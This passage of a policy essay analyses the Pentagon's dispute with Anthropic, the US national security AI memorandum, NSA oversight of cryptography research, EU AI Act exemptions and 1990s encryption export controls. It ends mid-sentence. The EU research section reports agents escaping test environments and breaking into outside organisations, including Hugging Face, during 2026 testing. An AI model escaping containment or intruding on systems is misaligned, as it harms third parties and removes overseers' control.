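In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, when they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's main AI platform, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not the two on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

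Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the Department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. The threats are hard to reconcile, because designating Anthropic a risk implies that it endangers the military, while invoking the Act implies that it is essential to the military.

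Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, including work unrelated to the military. He signed a formal determination on 3 March. Three days later the Department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026).

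Hegseth relied on two laws, and a different court hears challenges under each. Anthropic sued in both and got opposite results:

| | Procurement law for military systems (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
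| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: exclusion lawful, by two votes to one |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government's only justification for its three measures was a four-page memo, written after two of them had been taken. Its lawyers first argued that Anthropic could tamper with Claude through a back door. They later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model, and argued instead that they could not trust the company. Lin also noted that Pentagon officials kept negotiating right after the designation, telling Anthropic "we are very close here".

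The Washington case depended on the Supply Chain Security Act's definition of risk, which covers the possibility that someone may "sabotage", "manipulate" or "deny" the working of a system. Anthropic argued that Congress meant hostile actors, such as foreign spies. The majority held that the verbs require no bad motive. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) quotes the opinion as saying that what matters is "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, had supported Anthropic in court.

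Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, warning that under the majority's reading a contractor becomes a risk as soon as it is willing to enforce a licence term that the Department finds unreasonable. Her objection is strong, because most software licences contain restrictions. The majority's reading would let the Department apply a label designed for saboteurs to a supplier that had disclosed its terms before signing.

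The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws. The Department may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but Lin held that the wider measures, including the ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, were illegal. The judges did disagree about whether the same events violated the Constitution, and the Washington majority saw no violation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

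### Officials who still wanted Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about a month after Hegseth signed his determination, and officials soon looked for ways around the ban. In early May, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk but called Mythos a "separate national security moment". The White House was then drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the designation and adopt new Anthropic models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. Pentagon staff and contractors told Reuters that they did not want to give up Claude, which many considered better than the alternatives. By August, Lin wrote, the government was discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos "in an array of sensitive contexts".

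Lin took these talks as evidence that officials did not really fear sabotage. But Michael's distinction can be defended. The Pentagon could use Mythos to look for flaws in its software without making any weapon or battle plan depend on it, so suddenly losing the model would not disrupt combat operations. This defence works only if officials were worried about depending on a supplier that might withdraw, and not if they believed Anthropic would poison its models, because a suspected saboteur should not be allowed to search military software for weaknesses.

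### Who should set the limits on military use

The government's best argument is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or stop paying for an operation, but neither can replace the head of a private company. The two prohibitions are also vague. Intelligence analysts who study foreign messages inevitably collect some from Americans, and someone has to decide when that becomes mass surveillance. If the contract doesn't settle this, a commander might have to guess how a vendor's lawyers would answer. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor supplying a critical system while keeping control over its lawful uses.

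Anthropic's best argument is that the law was written when surveillance took human labour. US agencies can buy Americans' location records from commercial data brokers, often without a warrant. A team of analysts could study only a few people's records, whereas a model could piece together the movements of millions. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address", and this objection will stand until Congress acts. He objected to autonomous weapons because he thought Claude was not yet reliable enough. A developer knows its model's failures better than a customer does, but this objection will weaken if models become more reliable.

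Amodei did not ask for a say over operations. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Several rivals were also willing to sign, so Anthropic's refusal was not a veto. The government was entitled to buy elsewhere, as Lin also accepted, but the accountability argument does not justify stopping a contractor from using Claude in its payroll department. The argument would be much stronger if only one company had a model that the country needed for its defence.

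Anthropic's refusal probably did little to protect Americans from surveillance, because the Pentagon could take the refused work to other companies. Only Congress could set a limit that binds all of them.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June Trump made the government's position a general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs the armed forces, intelligence agencies and other national security bodies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff "without delay". Agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing so that staff would no longer have weaker models than the public. The memorandum does not oblige any developer to sell to the government.

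The memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Anthropic can limit an ordinary customer's access whenever it sees a breach of its policies, but a military customer has to agree first. This protects soldiers from losing a tool in the middle of a mission, but it also means that a developer that discovers misuse, or a dangerous fault in its own model, cannot act without the government's approval.

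Agency heads must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly shown "a pattern of conduct" at odds with the policy. They can grant waivers of up to a year for urgent operations, testing, sharing intelligence about threats and other critical uses. They must report each waiver to two White House advisers. An agency could presumably use a waiver to keep working with a company like Anthropic on a model like Mythos.

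The memorandum keeps several safeguards. Agencies may not use AI to censor speech, build in ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". They must test their systems and keep them reliable and controllable, and commanders remain responsible for respecting civil liberties. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy group EPIC, dismisses these promises as "lip service". That is too harsh on the testing rules, which require real work with deadlines. The criticism is fair on surveillance, because the memorandum forbids only what is already unauthorised or illegal, and Amodei's worry was about legal surveillance.

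Trump's Memorandum 11 replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum, which came with a public list of forbidden uses, including removing humans from decisions about launching nuclear weapons. Trump's memorandum rescinded that guidance too, and its public text has no equivalent list, though it also called for a classified annex. It gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. The law firm Crowell & Moring wrote in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) that the update might radically change the American approach to AI in warfare. Unless their contracts say otherwise, companies that have accepted "any lawful use" have accepted whatever the new directive allows.

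### The NSA as judge, tester and user

The National Security Agency decides which models count as covered frontier models and takes part in the 30-day government review. Memorandum 11 also requires it to write testing methods for AI across the national security agencies, help those agencies exchange models, and help developers protect their models from theft. The agency also wants to use the models itself, and it is part of the War Department, which has excluded Claude from its systems.

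VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slows their release, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, but doesn't name them. If that is right, it is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance in July that companies alone decide when to release models.

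It makes sense to give the NSA this work because, according to VandeHei, no other federal agency has the skills and staff to attack the best models and handle a sudden failure of encryption. The Commerce Department also tests models, but it doesn't run a code-breaking service.

The NSA gains when a model's public release is delayed. A model that finds software flaws is most useful to a spy agency before the agency's targets can use it to repair their systems. An official who recommends holding a model back may be worried about criminals, want to keep an advantage over foreign governments, or both, and outsiders cannot tell which. Nobody has shown that the NSA has delayed a model for its own benefit, but the other officials its director consults cannot block a designation.

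### The request to limit cryptography research

The conflict became concrete in December, over cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, passwords and private messages. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described how researchers used Mythos Preview to weaken HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and to improve an attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither finding affected systems in use.

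VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google later told the government that they were advancing unexpectedly fast on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Faisal's account of that report (*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, 2026), any further work was to stay with a small team coordinating closely with the agency. The request would exempt only researchers whose work the NSA can follow.

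The public had learned of the discoveries the day before, from two government notices that seemed to conflict. The NSA called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". But as The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out, the NSA and two other federal bodies said in a joint statement that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Both can be true if an attack is possible in principle but still too expensive to carry out.

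In a joint reply on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet and had promptly told the government. The weaknesses do not affect the new post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics and are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies have restricted access to the findings, will not publish their methods, and are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027, years earlier than they had intended. They did not name the weak algorithms, so a bank can't tell which of its systems to replace first.

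The statement did not mention a pause, and it cited Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026), she welcomed coordination with security agencies and careful disclosure of dangerous findings. She objected to slowing the research, arguing that adversaries can make the same discoveries and that nobody can assume mathematics will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in public confidence in the field.

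A pause could still give organisations more time to replace their encryption, which will take many of them years. Intelligence officials also fear that China could steal the laboratories' work and finish it. But a pause stops the laboratories from testing the replacements. Days before the warning, Anthropic had published AI-assisted work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind much of post-quantum encryption. Goldwasser judged that the new attack would need quantum computers of "astronomical proportions" to threaten today's systems. It is better to learn of such attacks before the whole internet has moved to lattices. A long or general pause is therefore a bad idea, though a short one on attacks against current systems is reasonable.

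All three companies have paused their work, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Anthropic's work has been on hold since October, and Google's nearly stopped in November. Sam Altman, who in June called the government's limits on GPT-5.6 "bad news", said the government was right to decide "who sees what when" on encryption.

The NSA is now considering further measures, including security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry, limits on what commercial users can do, and a first look for the NSA at any significant finding. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. Clearances normally go only to US citizens, so a clearance requirement would again separate researchers by nationality, including those who work for American laboratories.

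A first look would let the NSA learn of a weakness before almost anyone else. It could use that time to prepare a fix or to read foreign messages. In this case it warned the public, though the companies and the government had been talking privately since the summer. The proposals, as reported, set no deadline for future warnings.

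## What the EU AI Act leaves out

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) contains exemptions similar to those the US military gets from contracts and presidential orders. The Act bans some uses of AI and puts duties on those who supply or use it, but it does not list who may use a powerful model. The main exemptions are in Article 2.

Several exemptions depend on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network, while a system is a product that uses one, such as a chatbot or a camera that recognises faces. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document them, tell other developers how to build on them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses a systemic risk, the supplier must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The European Commission's *Commission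 starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* counts cyberattacks and loss of control among those risks. Systems have separate rules, and some of the strictest apply to high-risk uses such as policing, hiring and border control.

The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that legislators left Article 2's exemptions for security, research and open-source software unchanged.

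### Military, defence and national security

Article 2(3) leaves member states' powers over national security untouched. It also excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This applies to any type of organisation, so if a private company builds a targeting system only for the French army, neither the company nor the army has duties under the Act for that system.

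The Commission's 2021 proposal exempted only systems for exclusively military purposes. The member states' governments added defence and national security to the exemption in 2022. Investigate Europe, a group of investigative journalists, later reported, citing internal documents, that France had led the push for this change. According to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, negotiators settled the final wording in the last stage of talks between the governments, the European Parliament and the Commission.

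The governments relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, under which national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". A regulation cannot take away a power that the treaties reserve to them. Secrecy is also a practical reason for the exemption. An intelligence agency that described its systems to outside assessors, or entered them in a public database, could reveal to its targets what it can do.

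Civil liberties groups, including European Digital Rights and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, objected that the exemption protects vendors as well as states. A company could sell a system that scores people as likely offenders and avoid every duty in the Act if it and its customer call the purpose national security, a label nobody has to approve in advance. The treaty argument does not fully answer this objection, because setting standards for a private company's products is different from telling a state how to defend itself.

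### A model that goes from the public to an army and then to the police

The word "exclusively" is the main obstacle to this kind of relabelling. Suppose a European company sells a general-purpose model to the public. A defence contractor adapts it to recognise faces in drone footage, and an army uses the tool abroad. The army later lends it to the police, who want to find suspects in a crowd.

| Step | Position under the Act | Duties |
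|---|---|---|
| The company sells its model to the public | Inside | The duties for general-purpose models, plus testing, incident reports and security if the model poses a systemic risk |
| The army uses the adapted tool for defence | The tool is outside, but the original model stays inside | None for the army or the contractor on account of the tool; the company keeps its duties for the model |
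| The police borrow the tool | Inside, even if the loan is temporary | The police must respect the limits on live facial recognition now, and the high-risk rules once they apply |

The army's exemption is open to dispute because the tool was developed from a civilian product. On a strict reading of "exclusively", a product with civilian buyers could never qualify. But Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, omits that word and places a civilian or police system outside the Act when someone uses it for defence, with or without changes. A recital can help a judge interpret an article but cannot override it.

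The two passages are consistent if a judge applies the test separately to each sale and each use. The army's use would then be exempt because it is exclusively for defence, but the company's sale would not be, because it sold the model to everyone. The phrase "in so far" supports this reading, which is probably right.

This reading gives the contractor an incentive to sell the tool only to armies. It then has no duties under the Act for the tool, even if an army later lends the tool to the police. If the contractor also offers the tool to police forces, recital 24 brings it under the Act as the supplier of a system with mixed purposes.

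Article 2(3) also exempts military systems but does not mention models. No sentence in the Act clearly exempts a general-purpose model built solely for a European defence ministry. Its developer would have to argue that regulating the model would interfere with the state's power over national security, or that it had never placed the model on the market. The contractor in the example is less likely to face this problem. Under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a company that adapts someone else's model normally becomes the supplier of a new one only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original training computation.

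When the police borrow the tool, recital 24 makes them responsible for making it comply with the Act. That could be very difficult, because they may need test results and records of the training data that the contractor never had to produce for the army. Under Article 25, an organisation that makes a system high-risk by changing its purpose can also become responsible for the supplier's duties, which a police force is unlikely to have the staff to carry out.

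The government could also argue that the police are still protecting national security. This is plausible if the suspects are planning a terrorist attack, but not if they are pickpockets. Many investigations fall in between, such as those into a violent protest or a gang that smuggles weapons. Verfassungsblog warns that the difficulty of separating national security from public security will create legal uncertainty.

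### What the EU Court had already decided

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on whether national security work falls outside EU law in two judgments on 6 October 2020. One of them, *Privacy International*, concerned British intelligence agencies that collected phone and internet records in bulk from telecoms companies. The British government argued that the Treaty on European Union put this work outside EU law. The court held that acting for national security does not by itself exempt a government from EU law. EU privacy law applied because the government was making private companies process their customers' data, and that law did not allow the companies to hand over everyone's records indiscriminately.

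*La Quadrature du Net*, about French and Belgian laws, gave governments more freedom. The court accepted that a state facing a serious threat to national security that is genuine and either present or foreseeable may order companies to keep everyone's communications records for a limited time. A court or an independent body must be able to review the order. Ordinary crime, even serious crime, does not justify such an order. The court defined national security as protecting the state's essential functions against activities that could seriously destabilise the country, such as terrorism.

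Critics of Article 2(3) would apply the same reasoning to AI vendors, arguing that they are private companies like telecoms operators, so EU law should be able to regulate them even when the customer is a spy agency. But the court was interpreting a privacy directive that exempted only activities of the state. Article 2(3) exempts activities regardless of who carries them out, so it lacks the limit that let the court apply EU law to the telecoms companies.

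According to Verfassungsblog, a future ruling could bring the Act's scope back into line with these judgments. The court seems more likely to interpret "national security" narrowly than to discard the exemption. Police searching for pickpockets would then have to follow the Act, but a company selling a genuine espionage tool would remain exempt. That company would still be subject to other EU laws, including data protection law where it processes personal data for its own business.

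### Exceptions for the police

The Act covers police forces when they investigate ordinary crime, but it gives them several exceptions. The best known concerns live facial recognition in public places. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban it completely, but governments wanted to keep it for the police, and the two sides compromised that December.

Under Article 5, police may use live facial recognition to search for missing people and victims of kidnapping, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A national law must permit the practice, and a judge or independent authority must authorise each use. In an emergency, police can start without authorisation and request it within 24 hours.

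The bans around this exception are also narrow. Police can run facial recognition on recorded footage, which the Act treats as high-risk but does not forbid. The ban on systems that infer people's emotions applies only in workplaces and schools, so police and border guards can use them. Article 5 forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that someone will commit a crime, but a system that also uses facts about the person's conduct may be lawful.

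Normally, a supplier must show that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone uses it. In urgent cases, when public security or someone's life is at stake, Article 46 lets police start using a system without this check and without permission, as long as they ask for permission during the use or soon afterwards. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. However, officers who have learned a suspect's name from those results may still be able to find other evidence against that person.

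Article 49 requires suppliers and public bodies to register most high-risk systems in an EU database, but systems for policing, migration and border control go into a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can read. Entries in that section also contain less information. This secrecy keeps criminals from studying police tools, but it also makes it harder for a defendant to discover that police used one. The arrangement is still more accountable than the US list of trusted partners, because a supervisory authority outside the police force can see the entry.

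Legislators added another exception in 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material from 2 December, but allows exceptions under national law. Its preamble mentions police who produce such material for an investigation and testers who check whether a system complies with the ban. Without the exception for testers, a developer might break the law by testing its safeguards.

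The same amendment postponed the main requirements for high-risk policing systems from August 2026 to December 2027, because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make systems already in use comply, unless someone changes the design significantly before then. For the next few years, this delay will free police from more duties than Articles 46 and 49 do.

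### Open-source systems and models

The open-source exemption in Article 2(12) is narrow. It exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences from the Act, unless they are high-risk, involve practices banned by Article 5, or have transparency duties under Article 50, as chatbots and image generators do. The Act places few duties on other systems, so the exemption relieves their developers of little more than a general duty to support their staff's understanding of AI.

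Article 53(2) matters more because it covers general-purpose models. A developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and instructions for use under an open licence does not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators or for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. GitHub, Hugging Face and other organisations that depend on open software campaigned for lighter rules in 2023, arguing that volunteers and small laboratories could not meet the same requirements as a large company. France, where the open-model developer Mistral is based, also resisted strict rules for general-purpose models that year.

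The Commission's 2025 guidelines define "open" narrowly. They exclude licences that forbid commercial use or require separate permission once a product has a certain number of users. Meta's Llama licences contained such a limit, so publishing the weights was not enough to qualify for the exemption.

A model with systemic risk loses the exemption altogether. Its developer must test it and reduce the risks even if anyone can download it for free. This is a better rule than the US framework's reported exemption for every open-weight model, because the EU's exemption ends where the danger becomes serious. The rule's weak point is its computing threshold, since an efficiently trained model can be good at hacking without reaching it. The Commission can designate such a model based on its abilities, but by then people may already have copied the weights.

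### Research and testing before release

Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and used only for scientific research. Without such an exemption, a university would struggle to study a dangerous system, because it would first have to satisfy the rules for selling one. Article 2(8) covers much more of what AI companies do, exempting research, testing and development before a company places a model on the market or puts a system into service. It does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. Both the governments and Parliament wanted to protect research, and Parliament's 2023 position included the limit on real-world tests.

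The exemption also covers months of work at the largest AI companies, when a model may be at its most capable and its safeguards may be unfinished. Recital 97 also exempts a company's later use of its own model from the duties for models if that use is purely internal, is not essential to a product or service for others, and does not affect people's rights. The Act may therefore do little to regulate Anthropic's or OpenAI's strongest models if the company decides to keep them for its own staff.

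Two incidents in the summer of 2026 tested the research exemption. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. On 31 July, Commission officials said they were in talks with both companies, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models took effect two days later.

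By early September the Commission had sent its first formal questions to some leading developers. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, confirmed this without naming the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). In October Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) identified OpenAI and Anthropic as subjects of the inquiry. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports that the questions covered security, including whether the companies run models in environments the models cannot escape.

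Lawyers disputed whether the Commission had the power to pursue the matter. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry, who argued that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing, and that it was a stretch to treat an agent's escape as putting it into service. A Commission official replied anonymously that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has European customers. The Commission compared such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

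Scannell's interpretation of Article 2(8) is better, at least for an unreleased model. The exemption ends when a company supplies the model, and an accidental escape is not supply. The official's test of whether the model affects the EU market has no basis in the article's wording. The limit on real-world testing also gives the Commission's position little support, because the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and neither company intended its model to attack outsiders.

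The Commission can make a stronger argument from Article 55. It requires suppliers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. If a company later releases the model in Europe, the Commission can examine whether it took those risks seriously, and a break-in during testing would be useful evidence. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports a similar argument from people familiar with the case, who said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument would be much weaker against a company that never released the model.

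By 6 December the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that one could begin that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only requested information and was assessing the replies. If it finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The companies have good reason to answer the questions even if they doubt the Commission's authority over testing. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation of its model. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the detailed rules on how suppliers must give the Commission access to their models, which have been in force since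 10 August. Before it had these powers, the EU spent months asking Anthropic for access to Mythos, and the company agreed in June.

Enforcement also depends on the Commission hearing about incidents. On 9 October it convened its scientific panel of independent experts to discuss models escaping human control. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the Euronews report, the experts feared that many incidents go unreported. The public learned of the two summer incidents because the companies disclosed them. If Article 2(8) fully exempts testing, a company whose unreleased model breaks into another system may have no duty under the Act to tell the Commission, although criminal and data protection laws would still apply.

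### How other laws draw the line

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. Countries that join don't have to apply it to national security, but their security work must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights law. Article 2(3) of the EU Act contains no such condition. However, the convention gives no international body the power to fine a government that breaks its rules.

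The convention's exemption for research is narrower than the EU Act's. It covers research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A test in which a model breaks into a company's computers could lose the exemption if it exposes private data. EU legislators could adopt this wording to make developers responsible for dangerous tests without regulating every experiment.

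California and New York base their main exemptions on size. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the same threshold the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule used. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting that of affiliated companies, must publish a full framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York amended its RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, to follow the same general approach.

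A developer's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but has no product to sell can train a very capable model and still avoid the heavier duties. A revenue threshold makes more sense as a measure of which developers can afford to comply.

The RAISE Act also exempts accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. SB 53 has no comparable research exemption, but its computing threshold is so high that the law should rarely affect a university. A revenue test alone would not protect a large university, because tuition and hospital income could push its revenue past $500 million.

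California's SB 53 covers some of the internal work that the EU AI Act leaves out. Large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. But the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so a developer does not have to assess the risks of the military lawfully using its model in an operation.

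## What the encryption export controls of the 1990s showed

It is too early to know how the exemptions of 2026 will end. The closest precedent is the US government's control over exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the government exempted one group of foreign users after another, and in January 2000 it allowed most products to be exported to nearly everyone. Fifteen years later, researchers found that weak encryption built to satisfy the old rules still endangered ordinary websites.

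### Why encryption was a munition

Because ciphers had been used mainly by governments and armies for most of history, US law put encryption that keeps messages secret on the Munitions List, and a company needed a licence from the State Department to export it. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a National Research Council study requested by Congress, reports that officials could refuse a licence on grounds as general as the national interest and take as long as they liked to decide, and that no judge could review the decision. Anyone could buy or sell any encryption inside the United States.

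After talking to senior officials, the Council's committee concluded that the controls had two purposes. They delayed the spread of strong encryption, which helped intelligence agencies keep reading foreign messages. They also made American companies show the government their products before selling them abroad.

The rules sorted products mainly by key length. A key is a string of bits, each either 0 or 1, so a key of *n* bits has 2<sup>n</sup> possible values. An attacker with no better method can try them all, which is called a brute-force attack. At *r* keys per second, this takes at most 2<sup>n</sup>/*r* seconds, and half as long on average. At a billion keys per second, the times are:

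| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 585 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> | 10<sup>22</sup> years, far longer than the age of the universe |

Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of finding it by trying every possible key, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to find as a 40-bit key. A 128-bit key is too long to find this way with any number of computers an attacker could realistically buy.

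### The exemptions in order

The seven countries that Washington listed as supporters of terrorism, including Iran and North Korea, stayed outside all the later exemptions in this table.

| Date | Who benefited | Strength allowed | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 1996 | Buyers of mass-market software | 40 bits | Approved design |
| By 1996 | Banks | Any, in products built only for banking | None on key length |
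| By 1996 | Foreign subsidiaries of US firms, and banks' internal messages | Often 56 bits | Individual licence, usually granted |
| December 1996 | Exporters that promised key recovery | 56 bits | Progress review every six months |
| September 1998 | Banks and other financial institutions in listed countries | Any, in general-purpose products | Financial business only |
| December 1998 | US subsidiaries, insurers, health bodies, online merchants | Any | Limits on use and location |
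| January 2000 | All non-government users | Any | Technical review of most products |
| October 2000 | Governments of the EU and eight other countries | Any | Technical details filed with Commerce |

The 40-bit limit dates from a 1992 agreement with the Software Publishers Association, an industry group. The National Research Council found no analytical basis for the number and thought it was probably a political compromise. The State Department had printed the technical conditions in a newsletter instead of the Federal Register, so it could change them without asking for public comment. One condition set a 512-bit limit on the numbers that two computers use to agree on a key, and this limit led to the flaws that researchers found in 2015.

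Banks got early exemptions because officials accepted that the world's financial system needed strong protection. Banks were also the main buyers of encryption at the time. The committee agreed with the decision but reasoned that shops, manufacturers and their customers would need the same protection once they did business over the internet. American Banker's *Banks May Benefit from Call for Stronger Encryption* reported that the NSA had rebuffed even the banks when they tried to use Triple-DES, a strengthened version of the standard 56-bit cipher, without explaining why.

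At first, officials generally granted licences for American firms' subsidiaries, but they had not written this exemption into the regulations, and a seller could not find out in advance whether a particular foreign buyer counted as US-controlled. The committee heard about a multinational with customer support offices in China, where intruders apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encrypting the files would have limited the damage, but a Chinese company owned the site, so the exemption did not easily cover it.

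In late 1996 President Clinton moved non-military encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods with military uses. The Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) set out the new rules in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). A company could export 56-bit products for two years if it committed to building or selling products with key recovery, which lets officials with legal authority read encrypted data without the user's knowledge. The company had to submit a business plan with milestones, and the bureau checked every six months whether it had kept to the plan.

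The move to Commerce would normally have given exporters more rights, but Clinton's order stopped the rules on foreign availability from applying to encryption. For other goods on the civilian list, officials had to consider whether foreign companies already sold something equivalent, and exporters could challenge decisions before a judge. The order stated that encryption exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that courts could not examine the question without exposing secrets.

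The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998) acknowledges that exporters complained about the new system. More agencies reviewed each application than before, and a company with a licence for thirty countries had to apply for a new licence to add another country. The bureau fixed the problem with adding countries in September 1998. In December it dropped the key recovery plans and the six-monthly reviews. By then exporters had been selling 56-bit products for two years, but the government still lacked the worldwide key recovery system it had wanted in return.

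The same December rule, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items* (1998), exempted insurers, health bodies and online merchants in listed countries, but not foreign drug manufacturers or military hospitals. A merchant could use strong encryption to take orders and payments but not for general messages or joint engineering research, and a merchant that also made munitions could not use it at all. These limits must have been hard to enforce, because strong encryption hides what its user is sending.

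In January 2000 the government replaced the sector exemptions with a general one. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) let companies sell encryption of any strength to any private buyer outside the embargoed countries, and sell "retail" products, meaning ones widely available to the public, to foreign governments as well. Companies still needed a licence for other sales to governments. The rule gives no reason for the distinction, but foreign governments were the NSA's most important targets, and the agency probably most wanted to know about the non-retail products they bought.

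### How a bank's website unlocked a weak browser

Banks could have strong encryption by 1997, but their customers abroad had export browsers limited to 40 bits. Microsoft and Netscape, which made the leading browsers, solved this with a mechanism that Microsoft called Server Gated Cryptography and Netscape called International Step-Up. It worked like this:

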